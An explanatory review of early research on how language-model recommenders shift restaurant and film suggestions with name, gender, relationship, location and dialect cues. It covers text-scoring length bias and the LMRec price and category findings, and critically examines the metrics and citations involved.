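# Early evidence that language-model recommendations shift with race, gender, location and dialect cues

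## How language models recommend, and what counts as bias

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a large stock, such as films on a streaming site, restaurants in a city or job openings. Older systems work from records of behaviour. If people who liked the same ten films as a viewer also liked an eleventh, the system recommends the eleventh to that viewer. Around 2020, researchers began to try language models, which work from text, for the same job. Someone can type "Which restaurant should I take Keisha to?" and get an answer without the model having any record of past meals.

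The model processes the whole sentence, including the parts that express no wish about food. If its suggestions get cheaper when the name changes from Madeline to Keisha, the difference does not come from the user's taste. Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards understanding and mitigating unintended biases in language model-driven conversational recommendation*, call this *unintended bias*: a systematic shift in recommendations that follows from a detail with no bearing on preference. Such a detail, called a *cue*, hints at who the user or the user's companion is but states no preference.

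### BERT and GPT-2

The early studies mostly used two models, BERT from Google and GPT-2 from OpenAI. Both are *pre-trained language models*, meaning their makers trained them on large amounts of general text before giving them any particular task. The training exercise differed between the two.

GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word from all the words before it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 can assign a probability to any string of words by multiplying the probability of each word given the ones before it. It can also write text by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the end.

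In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model to fill gaps instead. They chose 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also gave BERT pairs of sentences and had it predict whether the second followed the first in the source text, which was true for half the pairs. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and the two main versions of the model have 110 million and 340 million parameters. BERT is good at turning a sentence into a list of numbers that another program can use, but it is not useful for writing answers.

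Both models are history as conversational systems, though today's chat models still start out with GPT-2's exercise.

### Three ways to get a restaurant out of a language model

Take the request about Keisha, and a city with a few thousand restaurants. One approach treats each restaurant's name as a possible continuation of the text. Put the request first, add "You should take her to", and compute with GPT-2 how probable each name is as the next few words. The most probable names are the recommendation. For a name $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, following a request $x$, the score is

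$$s(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, x)$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and since no probability exceeds one, an extra token can never raise the score. Suppose one restaurant's name has two tokens, each with probability 0.1, and another's has four tokens, each with probability 0.2. The short name scores 0.01, about six times the long name's 0.0016, even though each token in the long name is more probable.

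Sileo, Vossen and Raymaekers (2021), in *Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling*, tried this approach on films. They put five films that a user had liked into a prompt and ranked five candidates by the probability GPT-2 assigned to each title as the next entry. The user had rated one candidate highly and the other four poorly. The smallest GPT-2, which had not learned from any users' ratings, did better than a conventional recommender that had learned from fewer than 50 users' ratings. More important for bias, GPT-2 still beat chance with an empty prompt, so part of each score depends on the title rather than the user. Sileo and colleagues attribute this to the films' popularity, which presumably affects how often people write about them.

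A different approach drops the names altogether. BERT converts the request into 768 numbers, and a small added network, the output layer, turns those numbers into one score per restaurant. In the system that Shen and colleagues built, the calculation is

$$r = \mathrm{softmax}(B \cdot \mathrm{relu}(A \cdot h))$$

Here $h$ is BERT's 768 numbers, $A$ and $B$ are tables of weights learned in training, relu replaces negative values with zero, and softmax converts the final scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each restaurant is a position in the list $r$. The words in its name don't affect its score, so a long name doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

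Shen and colleagues trained BERT and the output layer together on restaurant reviews, one city at a time. They blanked out the restaurant's name in each review and trained the system to predict which restaurant the review was about. The training data therefore included no requests for recommendations. When someone asks where to take Keisha, the system processes the question as if it were a review, and the restaurants at the top of its list are roughly those whose reviews most resemble the question.

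The remaining approach, and the one most people now know, is to ask a chat model for a list. A chat model is a next-word predictor that its maker has trained further to answer requests. It replies in text, so researchers usually see a list of names without scores. Some researchers let the model name any items, and others give it a set to choose from. Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, put 200 restaurant names in the prompt, 100 American and 100 Indian, and asked for the best 20. They drew new names at random for each question and left out all other information, such as prices and ratings, so that any consistent tilt towards one cuisine had to come from the names and the wording of the question.

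### Zero-shot, fine-tuning and cold start

A *zero-shot* model performs a task with no training examples of that task. Scoring restaurant names with GPT-2 is zero-shot, and so is asking a chat model for a list. *Cold start* is a separate term, meaning that the system has no history for the user.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pre-trained model on data for one task, as Shen and colleagues did with their reviews. It takes much less computation than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning for any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Recommendation* (Liu, Zhang and Gulla, 2023) distinguishes between systems that fine-tune the whole model, part of it, or only the added layer. The difference matters for bias because training only the added layer does not change what the model learned from general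 text.

The person asking about Keisha is a cold-start user in all three approaches, because the system has only one sentence to work from. Zero-shot recommendation doesn't always involve a cold start, though. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026), Gan and Dong gave language models 25 films or songs from each user's history and asked for more, which is zero-shot but not a cold start. Venkateswaran and colleagues, following *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025), chose a zero-shot setup with a cold start because a cold start exposes the model's own leanings before any user data can correct them. One would also expect a cue to have the most influence in a cold start, because the model has so little other information.

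### Kinds of cue

The same request for a meal can carry very different hints.

| Kind of cue | In a restaurant request | What it hints at |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute stated outright | "Where should I eat? Keep in mind, I am Black." | Nothing left to guess |
| Name | "Which restaurant should I take Keisha to?" | Race and gender of the companion |
| Relationship | "Find a restaurant for my brother and his boyfriend" | Sexual orientation of the companions |
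| Place | "What should I eat on my way to the law office?" | Occupation, perhaps income |
| Grammar or dialect | "Arre yaar, I'm dying of hunger. Kahan milta hai tasty food?" | The user's background |

The name, relationship and place requests are modeled on sentences from a *template test* by Shen and colleagues. They kept a sentence fixed, filled one slot with different names, relationships or places, and compared the recommendations. The last row, from Venkateswaran and colleagues, is an example of *code-switching*, the mixing of two languages in one utterance.

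A cue can describe the user or someone else, and the difference matters. Keisha will eat the meal, but she is not the user asking for it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) instead attached the name to the user, with a line imitating a chatbot's stored memory: "User name is Tyrone". Dialect nearly always describes the user, because the user is typing.

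Other cues are harder to put in a table. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, had simulated users mention things that people associate with one racial group, such as an organisation where a student volunteers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) spread hints about food, hobbies and cultural references over a conversation, one per turn, without naming the group. Such hints may be the most realistic cues, because every request after the first message comes with a conversation history, as *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out.

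These cues don't all affect a model's answers in the same way, so a study of names can't stand in for a study of dialect. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salary and legal questions, and measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each prompt. Different lists of names associated with the same race shifted the answers in almost exactly the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and outright statements, and only about 0.49 between African American English and the other cues. These were not recommendation tasks, but the same caution about generalizing from one kind of cue to another applies to recommendations.

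### Two meanings of "linguistic bias"

Dialect is also where the vocabulary of the field gets tangled, since researchers use "linguistic bias" for two separate things.

One is a model's tendency to rank items by how probable their wording is, as in the example of the short and long restaurant names. This is more clearly called *text-scoring bias*. The other is *dialect bias*, a shift in output caused by the variety of a language in which someone writes a request, with the meaning held constant. An experimenter can easily tell them apart by giving every user the identical request, which removes dialect bias but leaves text-scoring bias, because text-scoring bias concerns the items.

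Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models as Recommender Systems*, reported "strong linguistic bias" in BERT and GPT-2, by which they meant text-scoring bias. Their prompt, as Liu and colleagues quote it, names the films a user has watched and continues "Now the user may want to watch", followed by a gap. The researchers wrote that sentence, so it doesn't reflect any user's dialect. Venkateswaran and colleagues use "linguistic bias" to mean dialect bias. In reviewing earlier work, they define it as a matter of language or dialect use, but cite the film study as an example because of its effects of grammar and sequence length. That study examined how models score film titles and doesn't provide evidence about dialect.

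Text-scoring bias persists in newer models than those in which researchers first noticed it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found that recommenders trained on Amazon data strongly favoured products with short titles when the system added up log-probabilities. The usual fix, dividing the score by the number of tokens, shifted the bias towards long titles. In the restaurant example, the two-token name averages −2.30 per token and the four-token name −1.61, so the longer name now ranks higher. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the last tokens of long titles. A system that may only produce titles from its catalogue has almost no choice left after "The Lord of the Rings: The Return of the", and these near-certain tokens raise the average. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) describes a different precaution, in which the score covers the film's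 name plus an end-of-text marker. This is meant to soften the penalty on longer names.

### When a shift counts as bias

A difference between two recommendation lists is weak evidence of bias, because rewording a prompt can also change the list. Gan and Dong reworded the instruction in their prompts in three ways, adding no information about the user, and measured how far the recommendations moved on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common). The average movement across their models and datasets was between 0.45 and 0.61. The definition of unintended bias requires a systematic difference, so a cue has to move the list further than an innocent rewording would, or push it consistently in one direction, such as towards cheaper restaurants.

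Even when a shift passes that test, people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions whose right answer cannot depend on race or gender, such as what salary to ask for when the prompt already gives the job, the city and the applicant's experience. Restaurant recommendations have no right answer, and a mention of a synagogue might be evidence of what someone likes to eat, while a mention of a law office is not. A user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the model to take race into account.

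Researchers have interpreted the shifts in three ways. Zhang and colleagues treat the bias they found as a side effect of scoring text, one that shrinks with training. Shen and colleagues think a trained recommender infers things about the person from a name, a relationship or a place. Kantharuban and colleagues accept some shifts as personalisation, provided the user meant to reveal the attribute and wanted it to affect the recommendations.

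## The view that the bias comes from scoring text and shrinks with training

Zhang and colleagues presented their film study at a 2021 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a venue for promising ideas that had fallen short. The idea was that a language model has already learned a lot about films from general text, so it might recommend them with little or no data on what people watch. The models did far better than chance, but their rankings also depended on how the titles read as text.

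### Recommending a film by filling a gap

The task was *session-based recommendation*, which means predicting the next item from the sequence someone has just watched or bought. A conventional system gives every film an identification number and learns which numbers tend to follow which. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote the sequence as text. According to Liu and colleagues, the prompt began "A user watched item A, item B, and item C", with film titles in place of the letters, and ended with a gap for the next film.

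Filling a gap in a text is called a *cloze task*. This one was a multi-token cloze task because most film titles take up several tokens. GPT-2 can score a whole title by multiplying its token probabilities, as in the restaurant example. BERT predicts one token per blank, so a five-token title needs five blanks. Titles of different lengths are therefore awkward to compare, because BERT scores each in a slightly different sentence and the number of blanks gives away information about the answer. With either model, the recommender scores the titles in its catalogue and ranks them from highest to lowest.

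Zhang and colleagues tested the models on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on limited data. The zero-shot models beat random recommendation "by a large margin" but showed the strong text-scoring bias. Fine-tuning reduced the bias, but the fine-tuned models still tended to do worse than GRU4Rec, a 2015 neural network that learns from sequences of item numbers and so has no titles to score.

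Zhang and colleagues give no figure in their abstract for the size of the bias or for the reduction. Venkateswaran and colleagues are a little more specific, mentioning effects of grammar and sequence length. A grammar effect might arise when the prompt ends in "want to watch", which calls for a noun, so *The Piano* continues the sentence more smoothly than *Say Anything*. "Sequence length" could mean the length of the candidate title or of the text about films already watched, and later work has found problems with both.

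### How much depends on the wording of the prompt

Random choice is an easy baseline, since even a recommender that ignored the user and always suggested famous films would beat it. Sileo and colleagues, who also used MovieLens, show more clearly what GPT-2 gets from the list of films and what it gets from the phrasing around them.

To find phrasing that people really use, they first searched Reddit comments from May 2015 for mentions of MovieLens films and counted the word patterns around the titles. Two titles joined by "and" appeared 387 times, three titles in a row with commas 232 times, "Movies like" followed by a title 196 times, and "Movies similar to" 25 times. They then compared prompts built on these patterns with a more explicit sentence from earlier research, which said that if you like these films, you will like this one.

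The explicit sentence did significantly worse. Sileo and colleagues settled on a bare list of titles separated by commas, which contains no request for a recommendation. Every prompt conveyed the same taste in films, so the difference came from the wording alone. The researchers still describe prompt design as "important but not critical" for accuracy.

A bare list of films works as a prompt because people on the web tend to list similar films together, and GPT-2 continues the list. But the text after such a list on a web page isn't always another film. When Sileo and colleagues let GPT-2 write freely after a list ending in "Matrix", it produced "and many more", followed by directions for clicking on part of an image. Both are plausible web text. After another list, GPT-2 listed real films, but it named *King Arthur* twice and included the novel *A Feast for Crows*.

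The researchers also had to change film titles from the MovieLens catalogue form, such as "Matrix, The (1999)", to the usual form, "The Matrix". This wouldn't affect a recommender that works with item numbers, but it probably would affect one that scores text, because hardly anyone uses the catalogue form in the middle of a sentence.

Naming more films in the prompt helped up to about five. Beyond that, the gains shrank and the results became less stable. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a longer list may read less naturally.

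The empty prompt, with which GPT-2 still beat chance, is useful because it provides a way to split a title's score in two. For a title $y$ and a prompt $x$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P(y) + \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the title's score with an empty prompt. The second is how much the prompt raises or lowers that score, and only this term can reflect the user's films. Popularity affects the first term, as does anything else that makes a string of words probable, including being short.

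Scoring text has an advantage despite the bias. Sileo and colleagues also tried BERT's other training exercise, asking it whether a candidate title was a plausible next sentence after the list. That method doesn't multiply token probabilities, so it has no built-in penalty for long titles, but GPT-2 still did significantly better. They attribute this to GPT-2 modelling how likely a text is, while BERT can judge the next sentence from simple signs of coherence. The zero-shot ability and the bias therefore both come from modelling how likely a text is.

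It is less certain how much of that ability is real recommendation. On their conference poster, Sileo and colleagues summed up the result as "1 GPT2 = 100 users", because the medium-sized GPT-2 beat a conventional recommender trained on fewer than 100 users. They also raised the possibility of leakage between web text and MovieLens. If GPT-2's training pages included MovieLens data, some of its success would come from memorizing that data.

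### Why the length of a title matters

In the restaurant example, every token in a name had the same probability. In real titles, the probabilities vary from token to token. Suppose one film has a one-token title, another has a five-token title, and the model gives their tokens the following probabilities after the same prompt.

| Title | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logarithms | Average per token |
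|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.002 | 0.002 | −6.21 | −6.21 |
| Five tokens | 0.05, 0.02, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.00065 | −7.34 | −1.47 |

The short title scores about three times higher on the product, but the long title scores much higher on the average. Much of the long title's advantage comes from its last three tokens, which are easy to predict and raise its average from −3.45 over the first two tokens to −1.47 over all five. *Decoding Matters* (2024) calls tokens with a probability close to one "ghost tokens". After removing them, it found that the items in its datasets had fairly uniform lengths, so it proposed to stop dividing by length.

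Li and colleagues tested what happens without division by length. They sorted products into five groups by title length, so that each group accounted for an equal share of the items in the test data. A recommender without length bias would give each group about a fifth of the recommendations, but the short titles got far more. Li and colleagues also checked how often users interacted with products in each group and concluded that popularity didn't explain the pattern. *IGD* (2025) likewise reports that ghost tokens still distort the search after the division is removed. It also describes a different problem with common tokens such as "The", which appear in many titles and do little to distinguish one item from another.

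As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose measuring a title's length by the number of choices it involves. If the catalogue allows $|V_k|$ next tokens at step $k$, that step counts as $\log_2 |V_k|$, the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to pick one. Suppose, in the invented example, that the catalogue allows 1,024 first tokens, then 32 second tokens for the long title, and that all later tokens are fixed. The short title then involves 10 decisions and the long one 15. Dividing each title's sum by its number of decisions gives −0.62 for the short title and −0.49 for the long one. The long title still scores higher, but the short title's penalty is now 1.3 times the long one's, compared with 4.2 times when averaging over tokens.

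Title length also biases how a model uses its input. A model weighs the tokens in its prompt when it makes a prediction, and Li and colleagues found that past purchases with longer titles, which have more tokens, received more total weight. One product's wordy name can therefore change what the model recommends from someone's purchase history. Correcting both biases improved accuracy by an average of 16.82% on a standard measure that gives more credit the nearer the right item is to the top of a five-item list. An improvement of that size suggests that length bias was making recommendations worse for users, as well as being unfair to some sellers. Li and colleagues also worry that a bias towards short titles would encourage sellers to give products unnaturally short names.

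### What training can change

Multiplying token probabilities would not penalize long titles if the model's probabilities matched people's viewing perfectly. The product for a title would then equal the share of people with that history who watch that film next, and the later tokens of a long title would have probabilities very close to one. Zero-shot GPT-2 is far from this ideal because it spreads its probability over everything that might come next on a web page, including "and many more".

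Fine-tuning on viewing records moves probability away from those other continuations and towards the titles people went on to watch. This is a plausible reason for the reduction that Zhang and colleagues observed. It also suggests that the amount of data matters, and theirs was limited. But more data may not remove the bias entirely, since Li and colleagues found length bias in recommenders already trained on Amazon data. The later evidence therefore supports the claim that training reduces text-scoring bias, but not that it eliminates it.

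The fine-tuned models may have fallen behind GRU4Rec because they still had to express their recommendations as titles. Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect evidence on this in *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*. They asked models to predict the rating a user would give a film, so no title had to compete with any other. They measured ranking quality as the chance that, given one film the user rated highly and one the user did not, a model ranks the first higher, where 0.5 is guessing.

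Without fine-tuning, the best language model in the study scored 0.71 on MovieLens. Using each film's average rating scored 0.74, and the strongest conventional recommender scored 0.80. A language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned to output a single number, also reached 0.80. It did slightly better than the conventional recommender on this measure but slightly worse on one of the two measures of error.

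In the same study, Kang and colleagues compared output formats by fine-tuning a smaller model in two ways on the same data. The model scored 0.76 when it chose among five rating classes, the way a language model chooses a token, and 0.79 when it produced a number directly. The form of the answer made a difference even with training.

This is only suggestive for the film study, because predicting a rating is a different task from predicting the next film, and the largest fine-tuned model was far bigger than BERT or GPT-2. But it shows that a fine-tuned language model can do at least as well as a conventional recommender. The case for using one without fine-tuning remains weaker. *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2026) still describes language models used directly as recommenders as lagging behind the best systems.

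### How later papers cite the film study

Researchers often cite Zhang and colleagues for reasons unrelated to bias. Kang and colleagues call the study one of the earliest to treat recommendation as a language task, and say that the models did surprisingly well but not as well as GRU4Rec. The 2026 paper on collaborative filtering lists it as an early zero-shot experiment with films. Liu and colleagues use it as an example of a kind of prompt.

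Venkateswaran and colleagues cite the bias finding twice, and their descriptions don't match. In their review of earlier work, they write that fine-tuning "ameliorates these issues", which is a fair paraphrase if it means that fine-tuning reduces the bias without eliminating it. In their discussion of limitations, they cite the same study as showing that linguistic biases "can be corrected using minimal prompting-based instruction strategies".

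The second description goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract, where they connect the reduction to training data. They used a prompt to pose the task from the start, and the strong bias appeared with that prompt in place. Liu and colleagues classify the fine-tuned version as one that keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model's parameters. Telling GPT-2 or BERT to ignore the length of a title probably wouldn't have worked either, because OpenAI and Google had not trained them to follow instructions.

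The difference matters because anyone can add an instruction to a prompt in a minute, while fine-tuning takes data on what people watched or bought, which a new service doesn't have. Venkateswaran and colleagues cite the supposed correction to suggest that the dialect effects they found might be weaker in a personalised system. The film study is not evidence for this, though it may turn out to be true.

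### Whether text scoring can explain a shift caused by a cue

Suppose GPT-2 scores the same restaurants for two requests that differ only in the companion's name, Keisha or Madeline. Using the split from earlier, the difference between a restaurant's two scores is

$$\log P(y \mid x_K) - \log P(y \mid x_M) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x_K)}{P(y)} - \log \frac{P(y \mid x_M)}{P(y)}$$

where $x_K$ and $x_M$ are the two requests. Each score contains the same empty-prompt term, $\log P(y)$, so that term cancels. A restaurant with a short or famous name has the same head start in both cases. A general preference for such names therefore can't explain why one companion gets cheaper suggestions than the other. At most, it affects which restaurants are near enough to the top of the list for a small push to make a difference.

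This argument doesn't rule out a looser version of the text-scoring view, in which the companion's name could change the probability of particular words in the restaurants' names. If "Keisha" appeared near "soul food" more often than "Madeline" did in the training text, GPT-2 would tend to move restaurants with "Soul" in their names up Keisha's list. This could be described as a side effect of scoring text or as a crude inference about the diner, and the two would be hard to tell apart with GPT-2 alone.

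If this explanation is right, the effect depends on the words in the restaurants' names, so it should vanish in a recommender that never scores those names. The BERT recommender that Shen and colleagues built never scores them, but its suggestions still shifted.

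## The view that a trained recommender responds to who seems to be asking

LMRec, Shen and colleagues' restaurant recommender, never scores the restaurants' names, so any shift in its suggestions must come from how it processes the request.

In the 2022 preprint *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, Shen, Li and colleagues attributed the shifts to "embedded stereotypes and contextual inference". On this account, LMRec has learned from text to associate certain restaurants with certain kinds of people, and an offhand cue is enough to trigger the association. The 2023 journal version makes the same argument, using a model with a slightly larger output layer, and adds a remedy.

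### Training LMRec and testing it with template requests

The training data came from Yelp, a website where customers review businesses. Shen and colleagues took English reviews from 2008 to 2020 for Atlanta, Austin, Boston, Columbus, Orlando, Portland and Toronto, and kept only businesses with at least 100 reviews. That left about 3.2 million reviews of some 11,900 businesses. Many of the businesses were bars, and nightlife was among the five most common categories in every city except Toronto.

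The researchers used 80% of each city's reviews for training and the rest for tuning and testing. Given a new review with the restaurant's name blanked out, the preprint's version of LMRec ranked the right restaurant first 48.5% of the time and in its top 20 79.9% of the time, averaged over the cities. Random guessing would rank the right one first less than once in a thousand tries. LMRec is good at recognising a restaurant from a description, but these figures don't show how well it answers requests.

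For the bias tests, Shen and colleagues wrote 18 sentences with a slot for a name, such as "Can you reserve a table for [name]?" They filled the slot with 87 first names from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertising, 44 associated with white Americans and 43 with Black Americans. If they combined every name with every sentence, they had 1,566 requests per city. For each request, they looked up the prices and categories of LMRec's top 20 restaurants. The tests for relationships and places each used their own set of 18 sentences.

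Most of the sentences with names describe a guest rather than the user, so strictly speaking they test whether LMRec responds to who the guest seems to be. The sentences about places describe the user, for example as someone finishing work at a bank.

In the paper's sample results, the top suggestion for Keisha was Caffebene, a cheap dessert and brunch place, while for Madeline it was Finale, a dessert place one price level up. The two names appeared in different sentences, so the wording could also have contributed to the difference. The group results are more informative because they average over all the sentences.

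### Scoring prices and categories

Yelp marks prices with one to four dollar signs, so a level 1 restaurant is cheap and a level 4 restaurant is expensive. To compare groups, Shen and colleagues collected all the recommendations at one price level and calculated what share of them came from requests with each group's names. They call this the *price percentage score*. For group $l$ and price level $m$, it is

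$$P(l \mid m) = \frac{|I_{l,m}|}{|I_m|}$$

where $|I_m|$ is the number of recommendations at that price level and $|I_{l,m}|$ is the number of those that came from group $l$'s requests. The two groups' scores add up to one at each level. If names made no difference, both would be very close to 0.5, because the two lists of names are almost the same length.

For categories such as pubs or bakeries, the researchers used an *association score*, which they adapted from an earlier test for bias in how language models represent words:

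$$B(c, l) = \frac{f(c, l) - f(c, l')}{f(c)}$$

Here $f(c, l)$ is the share of group $l$'s recommendations that fall in category $c$, $f(c, l')$ is the same for the other group, and $f(c)$ is the share for both groups together. Suppose pubs make up 6% of the recommendations for men's names and 2% of those for women's names, so 4% overall. The association score between pubs and men is then (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. With groups of equal size, the score can range from −2 to 2, and zero means the category is equally common in both groups.

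Dividing by the overall share makes common and rare categories comparable, but a rare category can get an extreme score from very few recommendations. If LMRec recommended South African restaurants only three times, each time for a man, the category would score 2, the highest possible value.

With equal groups, $B = 4P - 2$ converts between the two measures. The price result below would then be an association score of 0.78, slightly smaller than the gap in the pub example.

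### What 0.695 means

Averaged over the seven cities, the level 1 score was 0.695 for Black-associated names and 0.305 for white-associated names. This means that 69.5% of the cheap restaurants LMRec suggested appeared in response to Black-associated names, not that 69.5% of its suggestions for names like Keisha were cheap.

With equal numbers of requests, a cheap restaurant was therefore about 2.3 times as likely to appear on a list for a Black-associated name. The number of cheap restaurants this amounts to depends on their share of all recommendations, which the score doesn't measure. In the Yelp data, the share of level 1 restaurants ranged from 5.6% in Boston to 13.2% in Austin. The table shows what a score of 0.695 would mean if the recommendations had a similar share.

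| Cheap share of all recommendations | Black-associated names | White-associated names | Cheap restaurants in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 7.8% | 3.4% | 1.6 and 0.7 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 6.1% | 2.8 and 1.2 |
| 13.2% | 18.3% | 8.1% | 3.7 and 1.6 |

In the middle row, the two groups' lists differ by between one and two restaurants out of 20. "More than twice as many cheap restaurants" and "one or two more cheap restaurants per list" both describe that result fairly, but they give quite different impressions. Shen and colleagues call the tendency "extremely biased", which fits the ratio better than the difference.

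Because both groups get the same total number of restaurants, a gap among cheap restaurants must be offset at the other price levels. If 10% of the recommendations are cheap and split 69.5 to 30.5, the remaining 90% must split about 48 to 52. Consistent with this, the gap in the study nearly closed at level 2, where most restaurants are, and white-associated names had the higher score at levels 3 and 4.

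The gap at level 1 was large in every city. At level 4, Toronto, Austin and Orlando departed from the general pattern, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that local reviews affect the bias. Chance could also explain these departures, since level 4 restaurants were very rare, from 0.4% of the total in Atlanta to 4.5% in Boston. In Columbus, they made up about 0.5% of 1,038 businesses, or roughly five restaurants, so one restaurant entering or leaving the top 20 could noticeably change the score.

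The agreement between cities at level 1 is the best reason to believe the main result, because Shen and colleagues trained each city's recommender separately. The seven recommenders are not fully independent, though, because they all started from the same BERT, and an association from its original training could turn up in every city. The journal article also shouldn't count as a replication of the preprint, because its race scores match the preprint's to three decimal places even though it describes a different output layer.

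### Gender, alcohol and desserts

Gender affected prices less than race did. Prices for men's names followed the pattern for their racial group. Prices for women's names mostly did too, except at level 4, where the scores for Black and white women overlapped.

The differences between men and women were clearer in the type of place LMRec recommended. It tended to suggest gastropubs, brewpubs and bars for white men, and bakeries and dessert places for women, although Shen and colleagues found no strong association between white women and any particular category. Lists for Black women combined sweet food with vegan, vegetarian and national cuisines. Black men got mostly national cuisines, such as Cuban and South African. Fast food and food courts were strongly associated with Black names of both genders.

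The broad pattern is more reliable than the individual cuisines. Alcohol for white men and sweets for women appear in both versions of the paper. In the preprint, though, the examples for Black men were Syrian and Indian food instead of Cuban and South African, and those for women were cupcakes and donuts. Categories this narrow contain few restaurants, so a modest change in the model could reorder them.

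Shen and colleagues explain many of these results with social statistics. Men drink more than women, women report more cravings for sweets, and fast food is more common in Black neighbourhoods in the United States. These facts could well have affected Yelp reviews. But the researchers looked for a matching statistic after seeing each result, and with enough statistics, one can explain a shift in almost any direction. For instance, when the scores for women overlapped at the highest price level, they cited research showing that fashion recommendations for women tend to cost more. None of these comparisons shows where LMRec learned the association.

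### Same-sex couples and nightlife

The relationship sentences mention a relative and that person's partner, as in "my brother and his boyfriend". Shen and colleagues varied the gender of both people, so the requests covered same-sex and opposite-sex couples. They plotted nightlife categories by their association with the relative's gender on one axis and the partner's gender on the other. Casinos, dive bars and pubs fell in the corners for same-sex couples, and gay bars fell in the corner for two men. The researchers conclude that LMRec recommends more nightlife to sexual minorities.

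This is easy to believe for gay bars, since their reviews are likely to mention men and their boyfriends. The chart is weaker evidence than it looks for pubs and casinos. If each axis shows the effect of one person's gender averaged over the other's, as the description suggests, a category can appear in a same-sex corner even when the recommender doesn't suggest it more often to same-sex couples. The table gives two invented examples.

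| Couple in the request | Share of pubs, example A | Share of pubs, example B |
|---|---|---|
| Sister and girlfriend | 2% | 6% |
| Sister and boyfriend | 4% | 2% |
| Brother and girlfriend | 4% | 2% |
| Brother and boyfriend | 6% | 6% |

In example A, each man in the request adds two percentage points to the share of pubs. Pubs score 0.5 towards men on both axes and land in the corner for two men, yet same-sex and opposite-sex couples both get 4% pubs on average. In example B, same-sex couples of both genders get three times as many pubs as opposite-sex couples, but the differences cancel out in the averages and pubs land in the neutral centre.

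The result for pubs could therefore come from a simple link between men and alcohol, which had already appeared in the name tests. Shen and colleagues also report that nightlife was more associated with requests in which the first person was a man. Comparing the four kinds of couple directly would separate the two explanations.

### Workplaces and places of worship

The location sentences mention a place where the user is going or has been working. Shen and colleagues tried 27 everyday places, from a farm to a jewellery store, along with a church, a mosque and a synagogue. For each place, they averaged the price level of the top 20 restaurants over all sentences and cities, then ranked the places by that average.

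Fashion studios, law offices and psychiatrists were associated with higher prices, and convenience stores with lower ones. Among the places of worship, the synagogue had the highest average price and the mosque the lowest. The researchers suggest that LMRec links these places to income. For example, people who work at a law office or can afford a psychiatrist tend to have money, while most people at a university are students.

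Differences look smaller in average price levels than in the price percentage score. In the worked example for names, 13.9% and 6.1% of the recommendations were cheap. If all the other restaurants were at level 2, the average price levels would be 1.86 and 1.94, a difference of 0.08. A small gap between two workplaces therefore doesn't show that place matters less than race, because the two results are on different scales.

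The location results could also reflect where users are going rather than their income. Someone who asks for food "on my way to the law office" presumably wants a restaurant near it. Law offices and fashion studios are often in expensive districts, and reviewers sometimes describe what is nearby. LMRec has no map, but it could have learned from reviews to associate words like "law office" with restaurants in a business district. Mentioning a convenience store could likewise suggest quick, cheap food.

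If so, some of the shift would be useful information about where to eat, though an association with income could also contribute. Sentences that specify the neighbourhood and vary only the workplace would help tell the two apart.

### What else differs between the lists of names

The name test has a cleaner design because a name doesn't indicate where or what someone wants to eat, but the two lists of names differ in more than race.

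Some names in LMRec's test have other meanings. Its list for Black women includes Asia, Kenya, Ebony, Precious and Diamond. *Unequal Representations* (2020), a study of word representations that took names from the same source, left out the last four because of their other meanings. All the names it excluded for this reason were Black women's names. "Asia" could plausibly lead to Asian restaurants on its own. The white lists have a few names like this too, including "Jack", which could lead to whiskey through Jack Daniel's.

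These names probably can't account for the price gap. If the other 38 Black-associated names got cheap restaurants as often as the white-associated names did, about three-quarters of the restaurants for Asia, Kenya, Ebony, Precious and Diamond would have to be cheap for the group's score to reach 0.695, assuming 10% are cheap overall. That seems unlikely. The cuisine results are more vulnerable, because one unusual name could supply most of the recommendations in a small category.

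Tonneau and colleagues point out that researchers who send employers fictitious job applications have long known that names convey socioeconomic status as well as race. LMRec's cheaper suggestions for Keisha could reflect class as much as race. The outcome for Keisha is the same either way, but if class contributes to the gap, Black-associated names common among wealthier families might produce a smaller one.

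The rarity of a name may matter as well. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Word embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones and frequent words near positive ones. If the names for one group are rarer, a test can therefore find a negative association that comes partly from rarity. BERT works differently because its numbers for a word depend on the surrounding sentence, but it also has fewer examples to learn from when a name is rare.

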